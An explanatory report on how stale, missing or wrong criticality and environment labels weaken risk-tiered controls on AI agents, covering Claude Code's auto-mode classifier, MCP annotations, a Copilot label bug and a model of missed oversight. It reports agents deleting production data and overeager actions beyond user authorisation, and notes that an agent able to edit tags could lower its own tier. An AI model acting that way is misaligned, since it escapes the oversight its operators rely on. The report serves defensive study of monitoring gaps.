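# Stale and wrong criticality labels in the automated oversight of AI agents

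## What criticality labels are and how they can be wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by running commands on real computer systems. Having a person approve every command would use up much of the time the agent saves, so many organisations rely on risk-tiered controls. These controls sort each action into a tier, which determines whether the software blocks the action, asks a person, logs it or lets it through. To choose the tier, the control often looks up a label that records how important the system is, how sensitive its data are, or whether it is a live system or a test copy. If the label is wrong, the control applies too much or too little checking.

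Suppose a company sets up a database to try out a new ordering service, and an engineer tags it "test". The trial goes well, and over the following months the sales team moves paying customers onto the service, but nobody changes the tag. A year later, another engineer asks an agent to clear out unused test resources. The agent proposes to delete the database, the control looks up the tag, and the rule for test systems allows deletion without approval. The customers' orders are deleted, and the log records a permitted action on a test system. This happened because the tag, which was correct when the engineer added it, was out of date, not because any software malfunctioned. The case is invented, but agents have deleted real production data.

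### The inventory and its labels

The tag is one entry in an asset inventory, an organisation's record of its systems, devices, software and data stores, with facts about each. *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025) is a guide for operators of industrial equipment from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies. It says that organisations without an inventory do not know what they have or what to protect. The guide lists fourteen facts to collect first about every asset, including its criticality. Unfortunately, it leaves the department or owner responsible for the asset to the second priority group, although the owner is the person most likely to notice that a label no longer fits.

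A criticality label records how much harm would follow if someone damaged, misused or lost an asset. Scales vary. Microsoft's *Define your tagging strategy*, a guide for customers of its Azure cloud, gives low, medium, high, business unit-critical and mission-critical as example values. A data-classification label records how sensitive a document or dataset is and who may handle it; the same guide's examples range from public to highly confidential. An environment label marks a system as production (live, with real users), staging (a rehearsal copy), test or simulation. It may be a tag, all or part of a machine's name, or a sentence in the agent's instructions.

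An environment label shows whether a system is used for testing or production, not how much harm an agent could do there. Relaxing checks for test systems relies on the separate assumption that damage to a test system hurts nobody. If a test system holds a copy of real customer records, its environment label is still correct, but an agent that leaks those records does serious damage.

Different people assign the three kinds of label, at different times. Managers and security staff usually assign criticality when a system is new. Whoever knows the data assigns its sensitivity. *Data Classification Concepts and Considerations for Improving Data Protection* (Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues, 2023), a draft report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the data's business owner the main role, but notes that some organisations make employees classify the documents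 they write, and that software can do part of the work. It advises classifying data as soon as possible after someone creates, discovers or imports them. The engineer who creates a resource usually assigns its environment label. Microsoft lets customers attach tags by hand in a web console, through a central policy or in a deployment template, and every resource in a workload needs its own. The tagging guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, requires tags for an account's purpose and responsible owner, but makes the data sensitivity tag optional.

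### The federal scheme as a model

The US federal government has published its method for setting such labels in full. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), or FIPS 199, requires agencies to rate every information system outside national security by the harm a breach would do. It takes three security objectives separately. Confidentiality fails when someone sees information without authorisation, integrity when someone alters or destroys it without authorisation, and availability when people cannot get at it. Each objective receives one of three impact levels:

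- Low means limited harm. The organisation can still perform its main functions, though noticeably less well, and any damage, loss or injury is minor.
- Moderate means serious harm. The main functions continue at significantly reduced effectiveness, or people suffer significant harm short of death or life-threatening injury.
- High means severe or catastrophic harm. The organisation cannot perform at least one main function, or people die or suffer life-threatening injuries.

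*Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories* (Stine, Kissel and colleagues, 2008) explains that the levels measure the size of the harm, not its probability.

The rating starts from the types of information a system holds. For each objective, the system's value is the highest value among those types. FIPS 199 gives the example of a power plant whose control system distributes electricity to a large military installation. The system holds live sensor readings and routine administrative records.

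| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | not applicable | high | high |
| Administrative records | low | low | low |
| Control system, highest values | low | high | high |
| Control system, after managers' review | moderate | high | high |

The managers in the example raise confidentiality because a breach could also expose how the system itself works.

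A second standard, NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), or FIPS 200, turns the three values into one. The highest of them becomes the system's overall impact level, so the plant's control system is a high-impact system. If v(t, o) is the impact that a loss of objective o would have for information type t, then, before any adjustment by managers,

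overall level = the maximum of v(t, o) over all information types t and all three objectives o.

NIST justifies the rule on the grounds that a breach of one objective usually ends up affecting the others. The overall level then determines which of three baselines, or standard sets of safeguards, the agency tailors to the system.

Because the overall level is a maximum, some mistakes don't affect it while others change the rating of the whole system. If staff at the plant underrate the availability of the sensor readings, the overall level is still high because of integrity. If they overlook the sensor readings, only the administrative records remain and the whole system is rated low. Overrating a single information type is enough to raise the overall level.

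NIST designed the overall level for choosing a standing set of safeguards, and it suits single actions by an agent less well. Reading a file threatens confidentiality, editing it threatens integrity, and deleting it threatens availability. In FIPS 199's example of public information on a web server, losing confidentiality has no impact, while losing integrity or availability has a moderate impact. A control that uses only the overall level of "moderate" treats an agent that reads the page like one that deletes it. Keeping the three values separate would avoid this. CNSS (2014), the US Committee on National Security Systems' instruction for systems outside the scope of FIPS 199, does not adopt the highest-value rule.

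Connections between systems make it harder to rate each one separately. Route Fifty's *When systems are connected, can any be called low impact?* (2009) asked whether it still made sense to set controls by each system's sensitivity when the boundaries between systems were blurring. FIPS 199 rates a system by the information on it, and assumes for simplicity that this rating covers the worst case for the programs running there. Stine and colleagues have agencies also consider a system's use, its connections and the combined effect of the information it holds. Connections matter for agents because an agent with credentials on a low-rated machine may be able to reach a high-rated one from there.

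### From assignment to decision

A label affects an agent only after someone has assigned and stored it and the control has found it and acted on it. Under the federal scheme, many people help assign the label. The owners of the mission and of the information list the information types, a system security officer selects provisional levels, the owners and a senior security official review them, and the chief information officer joins them in setting the level for the whole system. Assigning an environment tag may involve only one person.

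According to Newhouse and colleagues, the two main ways to store data labels are to link them to the data in a catalogue entry and to bind them to the data cryptographically. They warn that unprotected labels can change or disappear. This is a problem for oversight because an agent with permission to edit tags could lower the tier of its own next action, even if nobody meant it to have that power.

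At lookup, the control has to identify from the command which asset the agent is about to touch, find that asset's record, and compare the stored value with the control's own rules. These rules are separate from the label. In the scheme that Newhouse and colleagues describe, each classification has a set of requirements for protecting the data attached to it, and technical staff put those requirements into effect.

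All of these documents concern systems and data that people manage, and they recommend practices without measuring how often labels are wrong. Their definitions apply to agents with little trouble, but their safety margins apply less well. People use a federal category to choose safeguards over the course of a project, so they have time to tailor the result and notice an odd rating. A control on an agent reads the label when the agent issues a command and acts on it immediately.

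### Five ways for a label to fail

The ordering database could have disappeared for any of five reasons. The customers suffer equally in each case, but the repair differs.

The database might have been an unlisted asset, meaning it had no record in the inventory. For example, an engineer might have started it for an afternoon's trial and told nobody. Careful labeling doesn't help until someone finds the database. CISA asks operators to update the inventory whenever a device enters or leaves the system, even under emergency procedures, and to inspect the site physically as well as survey the network.

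An asset can also be listed without a label. This can happen when tags are optional, and Microsoft warns that some Azure resources cannot be tagged. Labels can also be lost when data is copied. Newhouse and colleagues count keeping labels attached to data as it moves, especially between organisations, among the largest challenges for most organisations. Finding and labelling existing data is also still a work in progress, and in March 2026 NIST was still taking comments on a draft guide to commercial tools that search file stores and emails for sensitive material. When an asset is unlisted or its label is missing, the lookup returns nothing and the outcome depends on the control's default. The agent goes ahead if the control treats a blank as low criticality, and a person gets a request if it treats a blank as high.

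A label can also be wrong from the start, and Newhouse and colleagues describe several causes. People classify the same thing differently when policies are ambiguous, and manual classification is hard to keep consistent at scale. Some tools infer a file's sensitivity from its location, which works if the organisation strictly controls what is stored where but fails in a shared folder open to everyone. Data from a partner may arrive mislabelled, so the recipient should usually classify it again. A cloud service could likewise inherit a wrong label if an engineer reuses a deployment template for a live service and leaves the "dev" tag in place.

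The label in the invented case is stale, meaning that it was right when the engineer assigned it but no longer matches the asset. Stale labels are hard to catch because the asset itself may not change. The database kept its software, address and place on the network while customers came to depend on it, so a rule requiring an update when a device arrives or leaves would not have helped. Stine and colleagues tell agencies to revisit a categorisation at least every three years, or when the system or the business it supports changes significantly. If nobody reports the change, and it falls at a random point in a three-year cycle, the label stays wrong for eighteen months on average, and an agent could consult it thousands of times in that period.

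Finally, the label may be correct but the control may fail to act on it. According to Microsoft, Azure tag names are case-insensitive but tag values are case-sensitive, so a rule that protects "production" misses a database tagged "Production", even though any engineer would treat the two as the same. The label may also be in a catalogue that the control doesn't read, or nobody may have written a rule for it.

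Evidence about labels often doesn't distinguish between these failures. An audit that counts unlisted machines does not measure how many of the listed ones have a wrong label, and an inventory with every field filled in may still contain many errors. To catch a label that is stale or was wrong from the start, someone who knows the asset has to compare the label with the asset as it is now. That comparison won't show whether the control ignores a correct label, so someone also has to test the control.

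### Quiet and noisy errors

Labels can also be wrong in either direction. Under-labelling gives an asset a lower label than its importance or sensitivity warrants, and over-labelling gives it a higher one. Stine and colleagues write that, in a federal agency, too high a category wastes security resources, too low a category puts important operations at risk, and such mistakes compound across the organisation. The two errors have very different effects under a risk-tiered control, because usually only over-labelling interrupts anyone.

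Over-labelling is easier to notice than under-labelling because it produces blocked actions, approval requests and complaints, each of which points to the faulty label. If someone tags a scratch database "production" by mistake and an agent tries to delete it, the control blocks the deletion until an engineer reviews the request. The engineer sees that the database is worthless and fixes the tag. When an asset is under-labelled, the control allows the action without requesting approval, and the log shows the right rule for the recorded label. A reviewer who checks the log against the policy finds no error, because the reviewer is relying on the same wrong label. People discover the mistake when harm follows or when someone happens to compare the label with the asset.

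This skews how labels get corrected. People who suffer from an over-label ask for a lower one, but hardly anyone has a day-to-day reason to ask for a higher one. Labels can therefore drift downwards even if the people who first assign them err equally in both directions. Estimates of the error rate based on complaints and disputed blocks are also skewed, because they count mostly over-labels. A year without incidents may only mean that no agent has yet touched the under-labelled assets.

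The contrast has exceptions. An over-label attracts little attention if the stricter tier only adds a log entry. An under-label is sometimes caught by chance, and human operators made this more likely. For example, an engineer about to drop a "test" database might see yesterday's orders in it and stop. An agent can also check the contents if its instructions or training lead it to, but a control that only looks up the label does not require this check. As agents take over more of this work, fewer people see the data and can notice that a label is wrong.

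## How current controls on AI agents read labels

Government and industry guidance on AI agents now largely recommends asking for a human decision at chosen points in a long task, depending on how risky an action is, whether it is reversible and how sensitive the data are. Products that work this way get their information about risk from very different sources, and they also differ in what they do when some of it is missing.

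### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It originally asked the developer before doing either. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and over time people stopped paying close attention to them. Auto mode replaces most of the requests with automatic checks, in this order:

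1. Claude Code applies fixed permission rules. A "deny" rule blocks the action, and an explicit "ask" rule always sends a request to the user.
2. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, run without further checks. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
3. Edits to files inside the project folder also run, because the developer can review them later through version control.
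4. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks the action. This includes shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

Anthropic calls the last three steps tiers. An action is sorted into a tier by the type of tool and the location of the file, without a criticality label. Labels start to matter inside the classifier, which has two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking, and the second is slower and reasons in writing about whatever the filter flags. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. Manual approval resumes after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

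The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the output of its commands so that neither the agent's arguments nor text from a hostile web page can persuade the classifier to approve something. As a result, the classifier usually cannot inspect the asset. In the invented case of the ordering database, the agent might list the tables and find yesterday's orders, but the classifier would never receive that output. One exception is that Claude Code now gives the classifier the repository's current status before a command that could discard uncommitted work, so the classifier can check the asset's current state without a stored label.

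For most other facts about an organisation's systems, the classifier relies on a list of entries in plain English. Anthropic advises customers to write them as they would describe their infrastructure to a new engineer. Administrators can set entries centrally, and developers can add their own but cannot remove the administrators'. Claude Code ignores any such entries in a project's own settings files, since a downloaded project could otherwise bring its own permissions with it. Every entry has a default:

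| Entry | What applies until someone fills it in |
|---|---|
| Main use of Claude Code | Software development |
| Repository visibility | Private, unless the host and name or the conversation indicate otherwise |
| Public text-sharing services | Outside the trusted boundary |
| Isolation of the machine | An ordinary developer machine or build server with open internet access; requests for the machine's own credentials blocked |
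| Organisation, cloud providers, in-house command-line tools, secrets management, deployment targets, network, data retention | No information |
| Trusted repository and source control | The working repository and its configured remote copies |
| Trusted domains, storage buckets, internal services, package registry | Nothing trusted |
| Sensitive remote systems, protected deployment environments | Any host or namespace with "prod" or "production" in its name |
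| Sensitive data locations, protected infrastructure | Broad rules of thumb; for data, a guess from the content |

If a trust entry is blank, the classifier may block a harmless upload to the company's own storage. The developer then complains, and someone adds the bucket. Anthropic recommends starting with the defaults and filling in the remaining entries as blocks come up. This doesn't work for a blank sensitivity entry, which fails by missing a sensitive system. A production server called "orders-db" does not match the rule about names, so no block alerts anyone to the gap. Filling in the entry is also risky, because the named systems replace the rule about names. An administrator who lists three production servers and forgets a fourth called "prod-4" removes that server from the sensitive group, although the classifier's general rules against destructive actions still cover it.

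Claude Code can also draft the entries from the project's documentation and configuration, and from the hosts, buckets and command names in recent sessions. The user accepts or discards the whole draft. If the documentation is out of date, the draft may copy the error. Anthropic provides a command that reviews custom entries for ambiguous or redundant wording and for the likelihood of blocking harmless actions, but the command does not compare an entry with the system it describes.

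The classifier has more than twenty default block rules, which give some protection that does not depend on these entries. They cover actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage, production deployments and changes to shared resources the agent did not create. Some rules are absolute, while others allow listed exceptions or an action the user has specifically requested. "Clean up the repo" does not authorise the agent to overwrite a branch's history, for example, but a direct request to do so does. Similarly, an engineer who asks the agent to clear out unused test resources has not authorised it to delete the ordering database, and auto mode would probably block the deletion despite the "test" tag. But if the engineer believes the stale tag and asks the agent to delete that database by name, the request counts as consent, so the wrong label can still lead to the deletion.

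### How often the classifier errs

Anthropic has published error rates for three sets of actions. In "overeager" actions, the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls by staff) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
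| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also took the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. When an agent damages an under-labelled system, the damage may go unnoticed at the time, so such cases are the least likely to enter the sample.

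In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic also lists label mistakes among the threats, such as an agent mistaking a shared resource for a test resource. The published rates do not separate these mistakes from the rest, so they do not show how often the classifier catches them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, swapped the text of one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. This is strong evidence that people click through requests, but much weaker evidence about wrong labels, because deleting a database tagged "test" does not look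 clearly dangerous. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, so they lacked the knowledge that might lead a developer to doubt a tag in their own systems.

Weaker evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. The harm was on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Users could choose their mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

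Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, including repository visibility and git status. The miss rate across the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also added data-handling rules, so better facts about assets don't account for all of the improvement, but the result suggests that they help.

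Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. It stayed optional for Enterprise customers and for people who use Claude through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider, but Anthropic planned to change that within about a month. On 22 October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week, and that it would email Enterprise administrators before the switch reached their organisations.

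Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode for such work and checks each call by hand. This is a sensible precaution, but the user is assigning a risk tier from memory, so it protects only the systems they know to be in production.

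### Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. A server offers the tools, for example one that deletes records, and a host, the application in which the person works, forwards the agent's calls. The server's author can attach four annotations to each tool. The project's maintainers, in a post by Model Context Protocol (2026), set out their meanings and defaults:

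| Annotation | Question | Assumption if absent |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| destructiveHint | Can its changes destroy something, as opposed to only adding? | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside systems or people? | Yes |

These labels describe actions, whereas a criticality label describes an asset. A tool that deletes databases carries the same annotation whether the database is scratch space or holds customers' orders. The annotation doesn't go stale when a scratch database starts to hold orders, but the host can't use it to tell the two kinds of database apart. To treat them differently, the host also needs an environment or criticality label.

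Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, makes annotations optional. It requires hosts to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, tells hosts never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server. In practice, according to the maintainers, most hosts trust any server that someone has installed.

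Many MCP tools have no annotations. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, randomly sampled 400 of the servers in the official registry that run on the user's machine, and managed to start 195. Of the 194 that offered tools, 122 annotated none of them and 72 annotated all. Overall, 58.8% of the 2,766 tools had no annotations. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) covers 98,291 tools on remote servers and found that only 26.0% had none, but one publisher accounts for much of the difference in how often annotations appear. Even when an annotation is present, it may mean little. In the same study, servers set destructiveHint on 65.8% of tools, but the hint has no meaning for a read-only tool, and only 12.9% of tools had one that applied.

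Few hosts use the annotations. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced the source code of 41 popular open-source hosts and developer kits to see how they handle an ordinary MCP call under default settings. Of these, 32 do not prompt the user for approval, seven do, and one leaves the decision to a classifier. The remaining one, OpenAI's Codex CLI, uses the annotations and prompts the user unless they mark the tool as safe. In the 39 hosts and kits in the first two groups, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing. The specification's cautious defaults therefore have little effect on most of this software.

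Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation step (95% interval, 82% to 95%). The developer of one server, for the mapping program QGIS, turned confirmation off by default on the grounds that hosts already check destructive calls. When the researchers paired destructive tools with the 25 host applications in their sample, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code, lowered this to 47.5%, so the figure depends heavily on which hosts are counted. Asking for approval for every tool that lacks a reassuring annotation would cut the 60.7% to 5.4%, but it would also produce many more requests about harmless calls.

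Some annotations are also wrong. In the remaining 5.4% of pairs, the tool's author marked the tool as read-only or non-destructive, but Yao and colleagues classed it as destructive from its code. Including destructive tools that their automatic search did not flag raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts. The written descriptions that models use to choose a tool contain errors too. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) reports that 9.93% of 19,200 tools had a description that did not match the code, and 35% of 2,214 servers had at least one such tool.

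### Sensitivity labels in Microsoft's Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a worker's emails, documents and chats. Organisations can mark these items with sensitivity labels, Microsoft's name for data-classification labels. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* explains that an administrator can write a rule that keeps every email, Office document or PDF marked "Confidential" away from Copilot. An unlabelled contract does not match the rule, so the rule leaves it available to Copilot. In Claude Code, by contrast, leaving a system off the list of trusted systems leads to a block.

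On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising emails that did carry the label. Microsoft's advisory of 3 February attributed this to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared unaffected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent messages presumably include whole threads, and therefore incoming emails. Microsoft began releasing a fix in early February. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*, the fix was still incomplete in mid-February, and Microsoft had not disclosed how many organisations the fault affected.

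Microsoft replied that nobody gained unauthorised access, according to Ada Derana's *Microsoft error sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot*. That limits the harm, but administrators had written their rules to keep the material away from Copilot, and the rules failed in those folders for at least two weeks. The labels were correct and the customers had configured the rules properly, so even a perfect audit of labels would have found nothing wrong. Finding the fault required testing the control itself, for instance by putting a labelled message in each folder and asking Copilot about it.

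### Criticality scores in security tools

Many organisations already record criticality scores in their security software, and a control on agents could use these scores as labels. The software uses them to help human analysts decide which alerts and machines to look at first. An inaccurate score may delay an analyst's work, but the analyst still sees the alert. If a control on an agent used the same score, one that was too low could let an action through without anyone reviewing it.

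Elastic's *Asset criticality*, the documentation for one such product, describes four levels from low to extreme impact. A user, machine or service has no level until someone assigns one by hand, uploads a file or sends the value from another program. The empty field at least distinguishes assets nobody has judged from those judged low-impact. A control that uses these levels has to preserve that distinction, because a simple rule such as "ask a person if impact is high or extreme" treats unassigned assets the same as low-impact ones.

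In Elastic, uploading a file overwrites the existing criticality level of everything listed in it. An upload can correct thousands of labels at once, but uploading last year's spreadsheet can also restore old errors. Staff can also change a level by asking an AI agent to do it. An organisation that uses the levels to supervise agents would want to withhold that permission from the agents it supervises.

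Software from Trend Micro, another security company, works out each asset's criticality level. It collects facts about the asset from connected data sources, turns them into tags and re-evaluates the level every day. Trend Micro advises customers to connect as many sources as possible because the tags depend on them. Daily evaluation should catch a change that shows up in the data, such as new software on a server, but it may miss a change in what the business uses the server for. Customers can replace a value they consider wrong with their own and switch back to the automatic one at any time, but a manual value can also become stale if nobody revisits it.

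### The ARC framework

The controls described so far use labels to judge single actions or to rank assets. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, use them to classify the whole agent. An assessor gives the agent a score of 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high) on twelve dimensions, including how much of its work it does unsupervised, how many systems it can reach, whether its actions are reversible and how sensitive its data are. The assessor also records its level of autonomy from 1 to 5. The rules for the tier are:

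- Tier 3 if any score is 3 or the autonomy level is 5.
- Tier 2 if the highest score is 2 or the average is at least 1.5. Autonomy levels 3 and 4 also lift borderline cases into this tier.
- Tier 1 if every score is 1.

An average of 1.5 is impossible unless at least one score is 2 or more, so the average never changes the result. Apart from the adjustments for autonomy,

tier = the highest of the twelve scores.

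This is the US federal scheme's highest-value rule again, with the same weakness that one score can decide the result. Liu and colleagues illustrate the framework with a decision-support system, which advises people such as doctors but takes no action. The system scores 3 for data sensitivity because it uses regulated data, 2 on three other dimensions and 1 on the remaining eight. Suppose the assessor takes the data sensitivity from an inventory entry that still reads "internal" because it was written before anyone added patient records to the database. ARC would then give the system a 2 for data sensitivity instead of a 3.

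| | Correct label | Stale label |
|---|---|---|
| Data sensitivity | 3 | 2 |
| Sum of the other eleven scores | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 17 | 16 |
| Average | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Tier | 3 (high) | 2 (medium) |

The agent drops a tier and is no longer subject to controls such as outside validation, regulatory reporting and possibly board approval. The same mistake would not change the tier of the framework's example of an autonomous agent, which scores 3 on four dimensions and has the highest autonomy level. A wrong data label matters most for agents that appear low-risk in every other respect.

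It is just as easy to rate an agent too high. The purchasing agent in ARC's example has no score above 2, but overrating its data by one point would move it to the top tier.

ARC's scores for these agents are illustrative, so they show how the rule behaves but not how often assessors get a score wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that the result describes the agent only at the time of assessment. They recommend a new assessment whenever an agent's capabilities, tools or deployment change. If patient records are added to a database that the agent already uses, assessors might not recognize this as a change to the agent.

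### Where each control gets its label

| Control | Source of label | Who maintains it | Behaviour when absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode: trusted systems | Plain-English entries in settings | Administrators and developers | Trusts only the working repository and its remote copies |
| Claude Code auto mode: sensitive systems | Plain-English entries in settings | Administrators and developers | Uses broad rules, such as "prod" in a name |
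| MCP annotations | Hints attached to each tool | The server's author | The specification assumes the worst, but 32 of the 41 hosts that Yao and colleagues traced run the call without asking |
| Copilot's rule for confidential items | Sensitivity label on the email or document | Staff or labelling software; administrators write the rule | The rule does not apply, so Copilot can use the item |
| Elastic asset criticality | Level assigned to a user, machine or service | Security staff, by hand, file or program | Leaves the level unassigned |
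| Trend Micro asset criticality | Tags from connected data sources | The software, daily; staff can override it | Has less to judge from; staff can set a value by hand |
| ARC | Twelve scores and an autonomy level | The agent's assessor | Leaves out a dimension that does not apply to the type of agent |

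## How label errors turn into missed oversight: a simple model

A control still does some checking when a label is wrong, so a harmful action does not always get through. The damage depends on how often labels are too low and on how much more the strict tier catches than the light one. The simple model below estimates that damage. Its rates are invented round figures unless they come from a named source.

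### The miss rate and its floor

Consider the harmful actions that agents attempt on truly critical assets. Let u be the under-labelling rate, the share of these actions that fall on assets whose labels are too low. Let H be the share of harmful actions that the strict tier catches, and L the share that the light tier catches. The strict tier handles the correctly labelled assets and misses 1 − H of the harmful actions there. The light tier handles the under-labelled ones and misses 1 − L. Overall,

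miss rate = (1 − u)(1 − H) + u(1 − L).

Suppose u is 20%, H is 90% and L is 10%. The strict tier then misses 8% of all harmful actions and the light tier misses 18%, so 26% get through. Even with a perfect strict tier, 18% would get through, because actions on under-labelled assets never reach it. That share is u(1 − L), so it falls only if the labels or the light tier improve.

Rearranging the formula gives (1 − H) + u(H − L), so each extra percentage point of under-labelling adds H − L points to the miss rate, or 0.8 points here. The wider the gap between the tiers, the more under-labelling matters. Halving the under-labelling rate would cut the miss rate from 26% to 18%. Raising L from 10% to 50% would have the same effect, and so would making the strict tier perfect.

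If the strict tier is weak, even correct labels stop few harmful actions. The human testers in Anthropic's study of auto mode refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If the strict tier caught harmful actions at that rate and the light tier had no checks, 86% of harmful actions would get through with every label right, and 89% with a fifth of the labels too low. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known errors among approval requests and counting how many the reviewers catch, which measures H. To measure L, an organisation would also have to plant harmful actions in the light tier.

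A second control helps less if both controls use the same label. Two independent checks that each miss 26% would together miss about 7%. If a shared label sets the strictness of both, an under-labelled asset gets two light checks, and the pair misses 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9², or 17%.

### The case for tiering

Reviewing actions at random would remove the dependence on labels but waste most of the reviewers' time. Suppose agents propose 10,000 actions, 500 of them critical, and staff can review 1,000. Random review would cover about a tenth of the critical actions, or 50.

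Now suppose staff review the high-labelled actions first. If 20% of the critical actions are under-labelled and 5% of the other 9,500 actions are over-labelled, the high-labelled group contains 400 critical actions and 475 others. Reviewers can check all 875 and use the remaining 125 reviews on the 9,125 low-labelled actions. They reach about 401 critical actions, eight times as many as with random review.

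| | Actions in the high queue | Correctly labelled critical actions reviewed (of 400) | Under-labelled critical actions reviewed (of 100) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random review | none | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Tiering, 5% over-labelling | 875 | 400 | 1.4 | 401 |
| Tiering, 20% over-labelling | 2,300 | 174 | 0 | 174 |

This gain comes with less review of under-labelled actions, whose chance of being reviewed falls from 10% without labels to 1.4%. Even so, random review would prevent more harm overall only if an under-labelled action did more than about 42 times as much damage as a correctly labelled critical one.

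Over-labelling causes missed oversight by filling the review queue with non-critical actions. These are so numerous that the queue fills up once 6.3% of them are labelled high. At 20%, there are 2,300 high-labelled actions for 1,000 reviews, so reviewers who pick from the queue at random reach 43% of them and have no time for low-labelled actions. Labelling generously "to be safe" can therefore backfire. If an organisation halved its under-labelling to 10% but let over-labelling rise from 5% to 20%, its reviewers would reach about 191 critical actions instead of 401.

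*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a maximum load per reviewer in each tier to handle such overloads. Beyond that load, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers. Otherwise reviewers are likely to hurry, which lowers H when the queue is longest.

### How labels age

So far u has been fixed, but labels also go stale between reviews. A label is in effect a copy of a fact about an asset. Cho and Garcia-Molina (1999), in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, analysed the same problem for search engines, which keep copies of web pages and revisit them periodically.

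They assume that each item changes at random moments, at a constant average rate of λ changes a year. The probability that a label is still right t years after a review is then e^(−λt). Averaging this over a review interval of T years gives the share of labels that are fresh, and the rest are stale:

average stale share = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT).

For short intervals, the stale share is close to λT/2, so reviewing twice as often roughly halves it. The table uses λ = 0.2, or one change every five years on average.

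| Review interval | Stale on average | Stale just before a review | Stale on average if equally many checks come at random times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| One year | 9.4% | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| Three years | 24.8% | 45.1% | 37.5% |

US federal guidance allows at most three years between reviews of a system's category. The last column uses Cho and Garcia-Molina's formula for random checks to describe an organisation that corrects labels only when someone happens to look. Some assets then get two checks in a month while others wait for years, so the same number of checks leaves more labels stale than regular reviews would.

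The stale share of an inventory can be far smaller than its under-labelling rate. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 systems, of which 50 are critical, and every label is right on the day of a review. Each of the other 950 has a 1% chance per year of becoming critical, and none of the 50 stops being critical. Over a three-year review cycle, an average of about 14 systems at any time are critical but still have a low label. They make up 1.4% of the inventory but 22% of the critical systems. An auditor could truthfully report that 98.6% of labels are correct while the control misses 28% of harmful actions on critical systems.

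Cho and Garcia-Molina also asked how to divide a fixed number of checks among items that change at different rates. They found that checking every item equally often always works better than checking each in proportion to how often it changes. In one example, five pages change between one and five times a day, and the crawler can make five visits a day. The best schedule never visits the fastest-changing page, because its copy would soon be out of date again.

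That advice suits a search engine better than a control on agents, because the measure behind it counts every item equally, whereas a stale label on a payment system matters more than one on a scratch server. Labels also change much more slowly than news pages. When changes are rare compared with checks, the formula implies that an asset whose status changes four times as often should get about twice as many reviews.

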